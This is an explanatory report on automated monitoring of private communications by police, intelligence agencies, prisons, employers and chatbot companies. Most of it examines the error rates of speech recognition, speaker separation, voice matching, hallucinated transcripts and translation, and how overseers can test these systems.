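# Automated Monitoring of Private Communications

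## What automated monitoring of communications is and who does it

Automated monitoring of private communications is the use of software to examine calls, messages, images and meetings and select some for closer review. Police forces, intelligence agencies, messaging companies, employers and prisons all use it. The software may transcribe speech, translate it, search it for words, summarise a conversation or give it a score. After a match, an officer may listen to a recording or a company may close an account. In the harshest documented cases, soldiers arrest someone.

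Law and engineering both distinguish the content of communications from their metadata. Content is what people communicate, such as the words of a call or message, an attached photograph, or the picture and sound of a video meeting. Metadata records details such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and often from where. It can reveal a good deal by itself. For example, a record that a woman called a clinic at 8.05 and stayed on the line for four minutes suggests that she may have a medical concern, even though it leaves out what she told the receptionist. Computers have long been able to sort metadata because it is already structured. Speech and pictures are harder to process, and most recent changes in monitoring concern them.

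### Four settings

Lawful interception is access by authorities to the communications of a named target, under a legal order. In American criminal cases, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the tap will produce evidence of a listed crime, and the order runs for 30 days unless the judge extends it. Telephone companies have long had to make such access possible, but in July 2025 fewer than half of EU countries imposed the same duty on services like WhatsApp, according to Cullen International's *WhatsApp and other communication apps must allow legal interception* (2025).

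Bulk interception is the collection of communications in large volumes without a named target for each one. Analysts then search the stored communications, and each search is called a query. Much of what an overseer would want to control therefore happens after collection, when analysts don't need a judge's approval for each person whose calls turn up. Section 702, the US law under which agencies monitor foreigners abroad through American companies without individual warrants, falls somewhere between bulk and targeted interception. Starks (2026) reports in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* that the law had lapsed by 26 October 2026.

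In provider scanning, the company that carries the messages checks them itself, as with spam filters. Companies also look for known images of child abuse by hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of each file with those of files already identified. Companies do this scanning without a court order and need not suspect anyone in particular.

The remaining setting is workplaces and prisons, where the employer or prison controls the accounts or telephones and usually gives notice of monitoring. How much choice that notice gives people depends on whether they have another way to communicate. An office worker can send a private message from a personal phone, but a prisoner often has only the monitored line to reach family. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring* raises this point about consent.

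### Where content can be read

A third party can access a message on the network that carries it, on the server of the company that runs the service, or on the sender's or recipient's device. Ordinary encryption protects the message between each device and the server. Someone tapping the cable sees scrambled data, but the company holds the key and can read everything or hand it over.

With end-to-end encryption, messages cannot be read on the company's server either, because the sender's device encrypts them with keys that only the users' devices hold. Neither a network tap nor an order served on the company then yields the content. Most metadata remains available, because the company still has to know where to deliver each message. The content can also still be obtained from the devices, where it must appear in readable form for anyone to use it. Police can seize or hack a phone, a recipient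 can report a message, and software on the phone can check it before encryption.

According to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the annual count of wiretaps in American criminal cases, officials met encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. The report for 2015 listed only 13 wiretaps with encryption, 4 of which police could not read, according to *Warranted wiretapping?*, a review of the series by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. Hacking is the obvious way around encryption, but the public cannot yet see how often judges allow it in wiretaps. The courts will start counting with the report for 2028, due in 2029, but will leave out hacks that only copy stored data, according to SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026).

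### From capture to action

Most systems follow the same sequence in any setting. They first capture the communication, as when a telephone switch copies a call or a server keeps a chat. Software then transcribes speech, with mistakes that depend on the speaker and the line, or extracts text from images and documents. The analysis can be as simple as looking for a word or as elaborate as asking a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate more of it, whether the speakers are planning a crime. If the result is strong enough, the system raises a flag, an automatic mark that a message, call, image or person deserves attention. A person then reviews the flag, and someone acts on it or drops it.

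A mistake early in this chain affects the later steps. Suppose a caller says "I'm not bringing it on Friday" and the transcription loses the "not". Even if the analysis works perfectly, it may flag a sentence that nobody spoke. A reviewer who plays the recording will catch the error, but one who sees only the transcript or a summary of it has little chance. So an inspector needs to know whether anyone reviewed the call and what that person saw or heard.

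Many systems give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a set threshold. For example, a system might check 100 messages from a company's chat service for threats of violence, which 10 of them contain. It scores each message from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.8.

| | Really a threat | Not a threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

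The base rate is the share of examined items that the system is meant to find, here 10 of 100. Recall is the share of those items that the system flags (8 of 10, or 80 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was meant to find (8 of 12, or 67 per cent). The false-positive rate is the share of the remaining items that the system wrongly flags (4 of 90, or about 4 per cent).

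In this table the false-positive rate is 4 per cent, but a third of the flags are wrong. A buyer who confuses that rate with precision may suppose that 96 flags in 100 are right. Both figures also depend on the threshold. If the threshold were lowered to 0.6, the same software might flag 20 messages, 9 of them real threats. Recall would rise to 90 per cent, while precision would drop to 45 per cent and the false-positive rate would climb to about 12 per cent. An accuracy figure quoted without its threshold is therefore hard to use. The assumption of 10 threats in 100 messages is also generous, and precision falls as threats become rarer.

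### Why listening time used to be the limit

For most of the history of wiretapping, the main limit was how much people could listen to. Ten minutes of conversation take about ten minutes to hear, and longer if the listener must translate it or write it down. The US wiretap reports are the best public measure of what this work costs.

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, down from 4,148 in 2015, according to U.S. Courts. The average tap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963 to install and monitor, or roughly $2,000 a day. The courts' 2025 summary highlights only the largest taps, such as one in a California murder investigation that intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days. The clearest official figures for a typical order are older. In 2015 the average order captured 6,422 communications from 114 people, and 1,454 of those communications, or 23 per cent, counted as incriminating,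 according to U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*. In 2005 the average was 2,835 communications, with nearly the same share incriminating.

The share of intercepted communications that are incriminating seems to have fallen since. Comparitech, a consumer research site, added up the official tables for 2019 and found about 27 million interceptions, 13 per cent of them incriminating, though its own state-by-state table comes to slightly less. Very large wiretaps can skew such totals. One Pennsylvania order accounted for more than 2 million of those interceptions, barely 1 per cent of them incriminating. For 2020, Zuckerman Spaeder put the average number of non-incriminating communications at just over 5,000 per wiretap, more than double the 2010 figure.

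This share serves as a base rate. A judge had already found probable cause before each tap began, yet between three quarters and seven eighths of what the police captured was of no use as evidence. Monitoring that starts without a named suspect should yield a far lower share of useful evidence.

The figures are incomplete and may be unreliable. Prosecutors decide what counts as incriminating, and they interpret the reporting forms differently from county to county. In 2025 the courts received no prosecutor's report for 329 of the authorised taps. The reported average cost fell by 95 per cent between 2023 and 2024 because the 2023 figures included an implausible $4.5 billion for wiretaps in a single New York county. The series also excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance.

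The largest wiretap in the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* intercepted 2,084,741 messages in 59 days. At ten seconds a message, about twelve people would have had to read for eight hours every day of the tap to get through them all. Few investigations could justify that much labor, so police had a practical reason to choose targets carefully, whatever the law required.

Ron Wyden, a US senator on the Intelligence Committee, told The Intercept (2015) that governments' limited resources had protected privacy for centuries, and that once surveillance is cheap, only protections written into law will count. The journalist James Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the files leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. In an opinion piece, *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that even the National Security Agency (NSA), the US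 signals-intelligence service, with its enormous budget, collected far more than it could analyse. He writes that its best public success story was detecting one $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. Ball thinks AI has removed the limit on analysis and that policy and budgets now decide how far surveillance goes.

### Keyword lists, speech recognition and language models

Keyword lists were the first solution to the shortage of listeners. NSA analysts could already search intercepted text for chosen words, and in 2004 the agency gave them a prototype called RHINEHART that did the same for recorded speech. An internal memo, NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), describes its two modes. In one, the software checked incoming calls against set lists of words and alerted an analyst almost immediately. In the other, analysts searched months of stored calls, and could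 search them again as their ideas changed. The words could be obvious, such as "detonator", or indirect, such as "hydrogen peroxide". The second mode matters more for oversight, because storage made it easy to return to a call that had interested nobody at first but became interesting a month later.

Speech recognition then turned the search tool into an index of everything that came in. The agency planned to start a new platform, VoiceRT, in Baghdad in September 2006 to index and tag a million "cuts", or pieces of recorded audio, every day and to identify the language, dialect and speaker. For comparison, if every American wiretap installed in 2015 had captured the average number of communications, the year's total would have been about 17.7 million, which VoiceRT could have processed in under three weeks at its planned rate. Thomas Drake, a former senior NSA executive turned whistleblower,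 explained the change by saying "There weren't enough ears". The quote appears in *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, a news story copied to the Infowarrior mailing list. Drake conceded that the transcripts were imperfect but thought them valuable because analysts could search them.

There is strong evidence of what the NSA's speech-to-text tools could do but little evidence of how the agency used them. The figure of a million cuts a day, from an NSA memo made public in 2015 through the Snowden archive, was a design goal. The memo's success story, a Persian-language search that turned up an important call about the new Iraqi government, comes from the office promoting the tool and includes no error rate. According to Democracy Now!, the documents indicate that the tools were used in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico but do not establish how far the agency transcribed Americans'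 calls. When journalists asked Robert Litt, then the intelligence community's chief lawyer, how the law limited speech-to-text, he would not acknowledge that the techniques existed. The Intercept noted that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had not mentioned speech recognition in its detailed reports on NSA surveillance.

With language models, analysts no longer need to guess which keywords to search for. The best-documented case is Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the *Guardian*, described a large language model that the unit was training on intercepted Arabic conversations. One source put the training material at 100 billion words. Three Israeli security sources confirmed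 that the project existed, and an officer who presented himself as its leader had spoken about it at a public conference. The aim was a system that would answer questions about particular people. Existing models handled formal Arabic but struggled with spoken dialects, so ordinary calls were especially useful for training. One source described a casual call about waiting outside a school as "gold". The training material therefore included calls by people under no suspicion, and the tool may later help cast suspicion on people.

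The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The army was already using smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Two sources said it used these models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders who knew no Arabic could then pick suspects for arrest from the resulting lists. These details come from anonymous sources; the army declined to answer specific questions and said only that its process was rigorous and led by professionals. Intelligence sources said that in the West Bank, accuracy mattered less than the number of arrests the tools made possible, because a vague suspicion was often enough to hold someone for six months without charge. This is the most important point for overseers, because more accurate tools would do little to correct a system whose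 users require so little evidence.

Police forces elsewhere are buying similar functions, though the evidence comes mostly from sellers. *How a Large European Police Force Uses NEXYTE to Generate Actionable Insights*, a marketing case study by the surveillance company Cognyte, describes an unnamed force whose recordings piled up while its number of analysts stayed the same, until it risked missing the review deadlines in its warrants. The force thus saw a problem in the shortage of listeners that Wyden valued. The product transcribes and translates calls, matches voices across recordings and uses a language model to summarise long conversations. Cognyte claims a "significant reduction" in listening time and intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. It gives no count of calls, no error rates and no figure for important calls that the software ranked too low. A court would most want that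 last figure, because nobody may ever listen to a call ranked at the bottom.

The public record on intelligence agencies in general supports weaker claims than either their critics or their own leaders make. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which looked closely at the United Kingdom, concluded that agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. It based this on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, and acknowledges that much of it is inference. Agency heads have confirmed only milder uses: summarising, generating ideas and finding key information in large stores of data.

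### Prisons and employers

American prisons have recorded inmates' calls for many years, which gives the companies that run the phones an unusual stock of training data. One of them, Securus Technologies, began building AI tools from its recordings in 2023, with models tailored to particular states and counties, according to Business of Tech (2025). By late 2025 its monitoring tool had been in early use for about a year, Scripps News reported. The company's president, Kevin Elder, told *MIT Technology Review* that the tool could spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". That would be much harder than finding keywords, because people often talk about crimes, and planning is hard to distinguish from boasting, fear or gossip even with a perfect transcript.

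Securus also says that its monitoring has helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity. That may be true, but a list of successes cannot show how many innocent calls the software flagged or whether ordinary monitoring would have caught the same people. Prisoners' advocates also have objections that do not depend on the software's accuracy. Inmates know that the prison records their calls, but they probably do not know that the recordings are used to train a model. Bianca Tylek of the advocacy group Worth Rises pointed out that the company charges inmates for the calls while collecting the data. The recordings also include the people on the other end of the line, who are not serving sentences.

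Employers' monitoring tools began with email and now also cover workplace chat and recorded meetings. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Walmart, Delta Air Lines, Chevron and Starbucks were customers of Aware, an Ohio company whose software analyses messages in Slack, Microsoft Teams and Zoom. Aware said its archive held about 20 billion interactions from more than 3 million employees. It also said that its tool for measuring mood and "toxicity" reports on groups without naming individuals, but that a separate product for investigations can name them. Microsoft sells Purview Communication Compliance, which can check chats, email and transcripts of Teams meetings for breaches of company policy. Aware's customer list is fair evidence that large firms buy this software, but it does not show whether a department's mood score is accurate.

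### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies are a newer kind of scanning provider that checks what people type to their chatbots. Unlike a messaging service, an AI company is itself the other party to the conversation, so encryption between the user and the company doesn't prevent it from reading the chats. These chats tend to be frank because a chatbot feels private.

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messenger Signal, attacked the practice in an interview published in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Marlinspike said companies score everything users do for "badness" and pass the worst to human reviewers. Marlinspike called the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history" and proposed that laboratories monitor the models instead of the people. They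 would train narrow models to each spot one kind of bad behaviour, then use them to check the general ones. Marlinspike has a stake in the argument as the operator of Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations only the user can read.

AI companies monitor conversations with their chatbots mainly because some users mean harm. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that when a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, it sent the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account and report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At that time, it did not report users at risk of harming themselves to the police, citing their privacy. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had banned accounts after finding that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

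Marlinspike's alternative would solve part of this problem. A check on the model could stop it from helping with a break-in without anyone needing to keep a file on the person who asked. It would do less about someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, or who reveals a plan to hurt a neighbour while asking for nothing objectionable. A company that has chosen not to look at what people write will miss the warning signs in those cases. How much this matters depends on how often such cases occur among all the conversations scored, and on how many harmless people the reviewers read about to find them.

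## Turning speech into text and measuring the mistakes

Chatbot conversations reach a company as text, but software must convert a phone call to text before anyone can search it for a word or ask a language model about it. The conversion usually takes several programs in a row. The first finds the stretches that contain speech, the next groups those stretches by speaker, and another identifies the language so that a suitable recogniser can transcribe it. If investigators hold a recording of a suspect, voice-matching software may compare it with the voices on the call. A translation program may then turn the transcript into a language the analyst reads. Some products also score emotion from the voice, and the accuracy of those scores needs separate evidence.

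### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate. Testers have a person transcribe the same recording and compare the two versions. They count substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (added words), and divide the total by the number of words actually spoken:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a caller says "I will not bring the money on Friday, tell Karim to wait", and the recogniser produces "I will now bring the money on Friday, tell Karen to wait". Two of the twelve words are wrong and none are missing or added, so the word error rate is 2/12, or 16.7 per cent. But in the transcript the caller promises to bring the money, and the message is for someone else. A transcript that only dropped "the" and "to" would have the same error rate and keep the meaning.

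The score also depends on the counting rules. Testers usually ignore capitals and punctuation and treat "5" and "five" as the same word. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) found in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* that one further round of such adjustments lowered every system's error rate by about one percentage point. Two vendors' error rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same recordings with the same rules.

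A low word error rate is also weak evidence that a system gets the important words right. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 English workplace recordings full of identifiers, file paths and commands. A system's rank by word error rate was a poor guide to whether it got these items right. The best score for individual items was 91.8 per cent, but no system got every item right in more than 68.7 per cent of the recordings. Account numbers in a fraud investigation pose much the same problem.

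In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, the University of York linguists Harrington, Wormald and Buckley studied the harm that transcription errors can do in police work. They used CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, the open speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, to transcribe interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi-influenced English. The error rate was 10.3 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the errors were substitutions. Of those substitutions, 32.4 per cent changed the meaning but still made sense in context. Together, these figures imply about two such errors in every hundred words, or three a minute at an ordinary speaking pace. The researchers had edited each file down to a single voice, so a tapped call with two people interrupting each other would probably produce more errors.

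People often miss these errors when they check a transcript. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington told a House of Lords committee about an experiment in which participants had to correct machine transcripts. In one transcript, the software had turned "But yeah, no" into "Yeah I know", making a denial look like an acknowledgement. Only 40 per cent of participants corrected it. A likely reason is priming, in which people who have read a set of words tend to hear them in the recording.

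### Finding speech and separating speakers

A speech detector marks where speech starts and stops, and passes only the stretches it marks to the recogniser. The recogniser never receives speech that the detector misses. If the detector marks a slammed door or hold music as speech, the recogniser will try to transcribe it.

The way the program divides the recording also affects the transcript. Beck and colleagues, of the speech-technology company AppTek, recorded 128.6 hours of speech from 156 people in role-played call-centre conversations. They ran 12 recognisers on the same audio, divided in different ways. The table shows the word error rates, in per cent, for four of the recognisers. The software in the third column is Silero, a widely used open tool.

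| Recogniser | Cut by people | Cut by software | Cut every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Parakeet v3 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Granite 2B | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 42.9 |

Whisper's error rate quadrupled between the first column and the last, though the recogniser and the calls stayed the same. If a vendor quotes an error rate for audio that people cut by hand, it was measured under conditions that no automatic monitoring system will have.

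Diarization then works out who spoke when. Its usual measure, the diarization error rate, adds up the time when the software missed speech, marked speech where there was none or named the wrong speaker, and divides the sum by the total speaking time. Naming the wrong speaker is the most alarming of these mistakes in a criminal case, because it can attribute one person's words to another.

Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five systems that work out who spoke when, using 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and broadcast speech. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2 per cent overall, 6.6 per cent for English and 14.3 per cent for Spanish. Missed speech was the main fault in nearly every system. The missing pieces lasted about a third of a second on average and mostly fell at the start or end of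 longer stretches of speech. That is long enough to lose a "no", which people often say at the start of a reply.

Results are much worse on harder recordings. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 44.7 per cent on recordings from police body-worn cameras, made up of 23.0 points for missed speech, 14.0 for false speech and 7.7 for speech attributed to the wrong speaker. *Bengali-Loop* (2026) reports an error rate of 40.1 per cent for the best of three systems on long Bengali recordings, though the test used only 14 of them. Recording each party to a tapped phone call on a separate channel can avoid much of this trouble. An inspector should ask whether the network does this, and what happens when several people share one phone.

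### Identifying the language

Language identification produces a label such as "Arabic" or "English", which the system uses to choose a recogniser or setting. If the label is wrong, the whole transcript may come out as nonsense or, worse, as fluent text in the wrong language. A single label may not be enough, because many callers switch languages within a sentence.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) deals with Malaysian speech, where one sentence may switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. Zolkepli says developers favour Whisper for such speech because it handles language changes within a recording fairly well. But Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 31.8 per cent on 4,694 clips of real Malaysian speech, compared with 3.5 per cent on clear English read from books.

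The number of languages a vendor advertises is a poor guide to quality. Whisper covers 99 languages, and Zolkepli tested 58 of them using the character error rate, which applies the word error rate formula to characters because some languages do not put spaces between words. The rate was 7.5 per cent for the typical language, but the average was 30.5 per cent because results in some languages were very bad. Zolkepli also tested a version of Whisper that its developers had tuned for Malay. It matched the original on English, but its character error rate in the typical language was over 100 per cent. An agency that checked only its English results after such a change would miss the decline in other languages.

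### Matching a voice

Voice matching compares a speaker on a call with a recording of a known person. The software reduces each voice to a list of numbers, scores how close the two lists are, and counts a score above a set threshold as a match. A missed match means the target's call goes unnoticed, while a false match puts a stranger's conversation in the target's file. Researchers often summarise both mistakes with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two occur at the same rate.

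The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public tests of speaker recognition since 1996. The latest round used phone calls and video soundtracks in Tunisian Arabic, French and English, with between 5 and 60 seconds of speech to judge (NIST, 2024). Eleven teams took part, and systems did clearly better when teams could train them on any data they liked, according to *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025). *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) reports that a team from Johns Hopkins University and MIT had an equal error rate of 3.6 per cent with free choice of data and 6.0 per cent with only the data that NIST specified. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.5 and 6.7 per cent for another team.

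Even error rates this low can produce mostly false matches when few of the calls involve the target. Suppose police check 1,000 calls, 10 of which involve the target. At an equal error rate of 3.6 per cent, the software finds nearly all 10 but also wrongly matches about 36 of the other 990 calls, so only about one match in five is right.

NIST builds this problem into its scoring. It gives both mistakes the same cost but assumes that the target is rare:

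Cost = missed-match rate + β × false-match rate, where β = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of recordings in which the target speaks. NIST uses 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, which makes β 99 and 199, and averages the two costs. Software that never declared a match would score 1. The Johns Hopkins–MIT system scored 0.366. A system that missed 22 per cent of the target's calls and wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand would get the same score. So a threshold strict enough to protect strangers can miss many of the calls investigators want.

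Setting the threshold is a separate skill from building the system. Villalba and colleagues set the scale of one of their systems with recordings they had set aside for that purpose, and it scored 0.395. When they used recordings that had also helped to train the system, it scored 1.04, slightly worse than never declaring a match.

The error rate also depends on where the recordings come from. In a later version of the Johns Hopkins–MIT system, the equal error rate was 2.98 per cent when both recordings were of the same type, and 3.77 per cent when one was a phone call and the other a video soundtrack. A change of language made less difference. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, show a much larger gap between tests. One model had an equal error rate of 0.76 per cent on a popular test made from web videos and about 8 per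 cent on NIST's. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower figure to a police force whose recordings are more like those in NIST's test. NIST bars participants from advertising their standing in its evaluations, so buyers should be wary of a brochure advertising a NIST ranking.

### Telephone, noisy and accented speech

Published error rates of 2 or 3 per cent usually come from tests on recordings of people reading aloud in clear English. Phone calls are harder to transcribe because callers interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested two speech language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, on English speeches from the European Parliament and on CALLHOME, an old collection of telephone conversations. Word error rates rose from about 7 per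 cent on the speeches to 20.9 and 18.7 per cent on the calls. Background noise has a similar effect. When Zolkepli mixed speech with noise at five levels, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 34.5 per cent.

The best-known evidence on accents is from 2020, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial recognisers on Black and white Americans. The systems made 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. They did worst on Black men, with 41. Newer systems make far fewer errors. In Beck and colleagues' call-centre test, 12 recognisers averaged 10.1 errors per hundred words for African American English and 7.1 for General American. The gap has shrunk from 16 errors per hundred words to 3, but the newer recognisers still make about 40 per cent more errors for African American speakers. The two tests used different recordings, and only one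 of the ten African American speakers in the newer test was a man, so it cannot show whether recognisers now do much better on Black men.

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents than with others. Beck and colleagues tested 12 recognisers and found average error rates ranging from 6.2 per cent for Australian English to 14.8 per cent for Singaporean English, with Scottish English at 14.1 per cent and Chinese English at 14.6 per cent. The best recogniser, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had lower error rates for every accent, but its rate for Scottish speakers (11.1 per cent) was still more than twice its rate for Australians (4.7 per cent). The recordings were polite service conversations, mostly made in quiet homes, so the software would probably make more mistakes in less favourable conditions.

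Some results are much worse. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports word error rates of about 38 per cent on Nepali-accented English for Whisper Large and another strong recogniser, against 2 to 3 per cent on clear read English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average rates as low as 12 to 18 per cent for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25 per cent for many systems on West and North African accents. Most systems got more than 40 per cent of words wrong in tests of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands, which are close to what an investigator tracing money would want to know.

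Koenecke argued in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that collecting more data is not enough and that developers need to keep testing across dialects. Beck and colleagues' figures support that. Between Whisper's second and third large versions, the error rate for Indian English fell from 33.0 to 11.9 per cent, while the rate for South African English rose from 16.2 to 19.1 per cent.

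Recognisers also make many mistakes on one-word answers. In *CARB* (2026), a test of short spoken answers, word error rates for single words ranged from 34 to 68 per cent depending on the system, and errors were about twice as common for heavily accented speakers as for native speakers. When a spoken answer was wrong, the recognisers sometimes replaced it with the one a listener would expect. Giving the software more context reduced errors overall but made these false corrections more common. An agency may face the same trade-off if it gives a recogniser a list of suspects' names. The software would probably catch "Karim" more often, but it might also turn a real "Karen" into "Karim".

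The York researchers oppose using automatic transcription on poor recordings, including those from hidden microphones, and Harrington told the Lords that it has no place there at present. In one recording from a noisy pub, a system turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage". People make such mistakes too. Harrington described a police transcript in which men discussing how much they could lift at the gym seemed to be discussing drug weights. An expert may need 60 to 100 times the length of a poor recording to transcribe it carefully, which makes software tempting.

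Several police forces in England and Wales told the University of York group they were exploring speech recognition for body-worn video and emergency calls. Harrington urged extreme caution, especially with the video, because the person speaking is often far from the microphone. The university's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) presents recommendations for careful management and human oversight.

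### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences that match nothing in the recording, an error that researchers call hallucination. In 2024, Koenecke and others used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to Zolkepli's summary of the results, about 1 per cent of transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38 per cent of those were harmful, for example because they added violence. People who paused for longer had more invented text in their transcripts.

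Whisper's design helps explain this. Part of it works like a language model, predicting the next words from both the preceding text and the audio. When the audio is faint or absent, it relies on patterns it learned from text. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports internal measurements showing that a similar system gave almost no weight to the audio while producing invented words. Larger models may be more prone to this fault because they have learned stronger patterns from text.

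Whisper is still widely used. Its large-v3 model gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival. When Zolkepli played it 42 clips of plain room noise, it produced words for 61.9 per cent of them. It did so for 97 per cent of 600 music clips, which matters when tapped calls include hold music. Rates differ between tests. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites one in which the same model produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings without speech.

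Training a recogniser to produce no text when nobody is speaking may also make it miss real speech. The version in Zolkepli's comparison that did best at staying silent produced words for only 9.3 per cent of non-speech sounds, against 89.9 per cent for large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1 per cent of phrases that people really spoke, against 69.8 per cent. In monitoring, invented words create false evidence, while missed speech loses real evidence, including evidence that might clear someone. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and genuine examples of the phrases it tends to invent. The rate at which it produced words for room noise fell to 2.4 per cent, and its recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7 per cent. It still produced words for 47.8 per cent of real recordings that contained no voice.

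Newer recognisers have the same weakness. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on 3,611 short pieces of English company earnings calls. Every model invented text, in between 21.4 and 43.8 per cent of the pieces depending on the model. The researchers had picked pieces on which the models disagreed, so ordinary calls should have far lower rates. Transcripts with invented text had word error rates as low as 6.25 per cent.

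Many of the invented words were small, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". They do little damage in an earnings call, but an invented "yes" in a tapped conversation about a delivery could be used as evidence that someone agreed to it. Software that looks for invented text doesn't solve the problem. Barański and colleagues' best detector had a recall of 58.5 per cent and a precision of 53.9 per cent, so it missed about four in ten invented passages, and nearly half of its warnings were wrong.

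Speech language models, which can both process audio and handle general text tasks, also invent words. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled 15.8 and 20.6 per cent of their two models' telephone transcripts as invented, against 1.1 per cent for parliamentary English. They used an automatic rule that looked for large differences from the true words. Because they had tuned the rule on parliamentary speech, it may have counted some ordinary transcription errors in phone calls as invention. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), testers played models a recording with no intelligible speech and asked what the speaker said. GPT-4o Audio Preview answered with a sentence about rising tuition costs and Gemini 2.5 Flash with one about a film, while a smaller model correctly reported white noise. This single example doesn't show how often models make such errors, and companies have since replaced both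 of the larger models.

### Translating what the caller said

Machine translation usually starts from the transcript, so transcription mistakes carry over and translation adds more. If 90 per cent of sentences keep their meaning through transcription and 90 per cent of those keep it through translation, only 81 per cent keep it through both. Translation also makes mistakes harder to notice. Someone who reads the original language can see that a transcript is garbled, but a translation program may turn it into a smooth English sentence. Some newer systems translate foreign speech directly into English text, leaving no transcript in the original language to check.

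Word error rate does not suit translation, because a sentence can have many correct translations. Testers instead compare the output with a human translation and judge whether the meaning is the same. Agencies have good reason to run this test on their own recordings, because intercepted calls are full of dialect and slang. Even the models that Israeli military intelligence had before it built its own had trouble with spoken Arabic dialects.

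The UK Ministry of Justice's *Using AI to analyse foreign-language audio* (2026) compares models from several leading AI companies with human translations for accuracy, consistency and usefulness. The recordings could include slang, informal language, people talking at once and poor sound. It concludes that tools that do well on standard tests do not always do as well on operational recordings, and that human judgement is still essential for nuance. The ministry published no error rates and did not name the languages or the companies. Other agencies therefore have good reason to run a similar test, but they cannot use this one to choose a product. A legislator could reasonably ask the ministry for the figures.

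### How an overseer can test this stage

An overseer should test the whole chain on a sample of all the agency's recordings, including calls the system never flagged, because the software may have missed an important call by garbling it. Public test sets are a poor substitute because developers may have trained their models on them.

The sample needs enough recordings from each language and each level of audio quality, because a simple random sample can hide a serious failure. If 90 per cent of an agency's calls are in clear English with a word error rate of 8 per cent, and the rest are in Somali with a rate of 40 per cent, the overall rate would be 11.2 per cent. That looks respectable, but the Somali transcripts would be close to useless. The test should also include silence, hold music and street noise, where any word in the transcript is an error.

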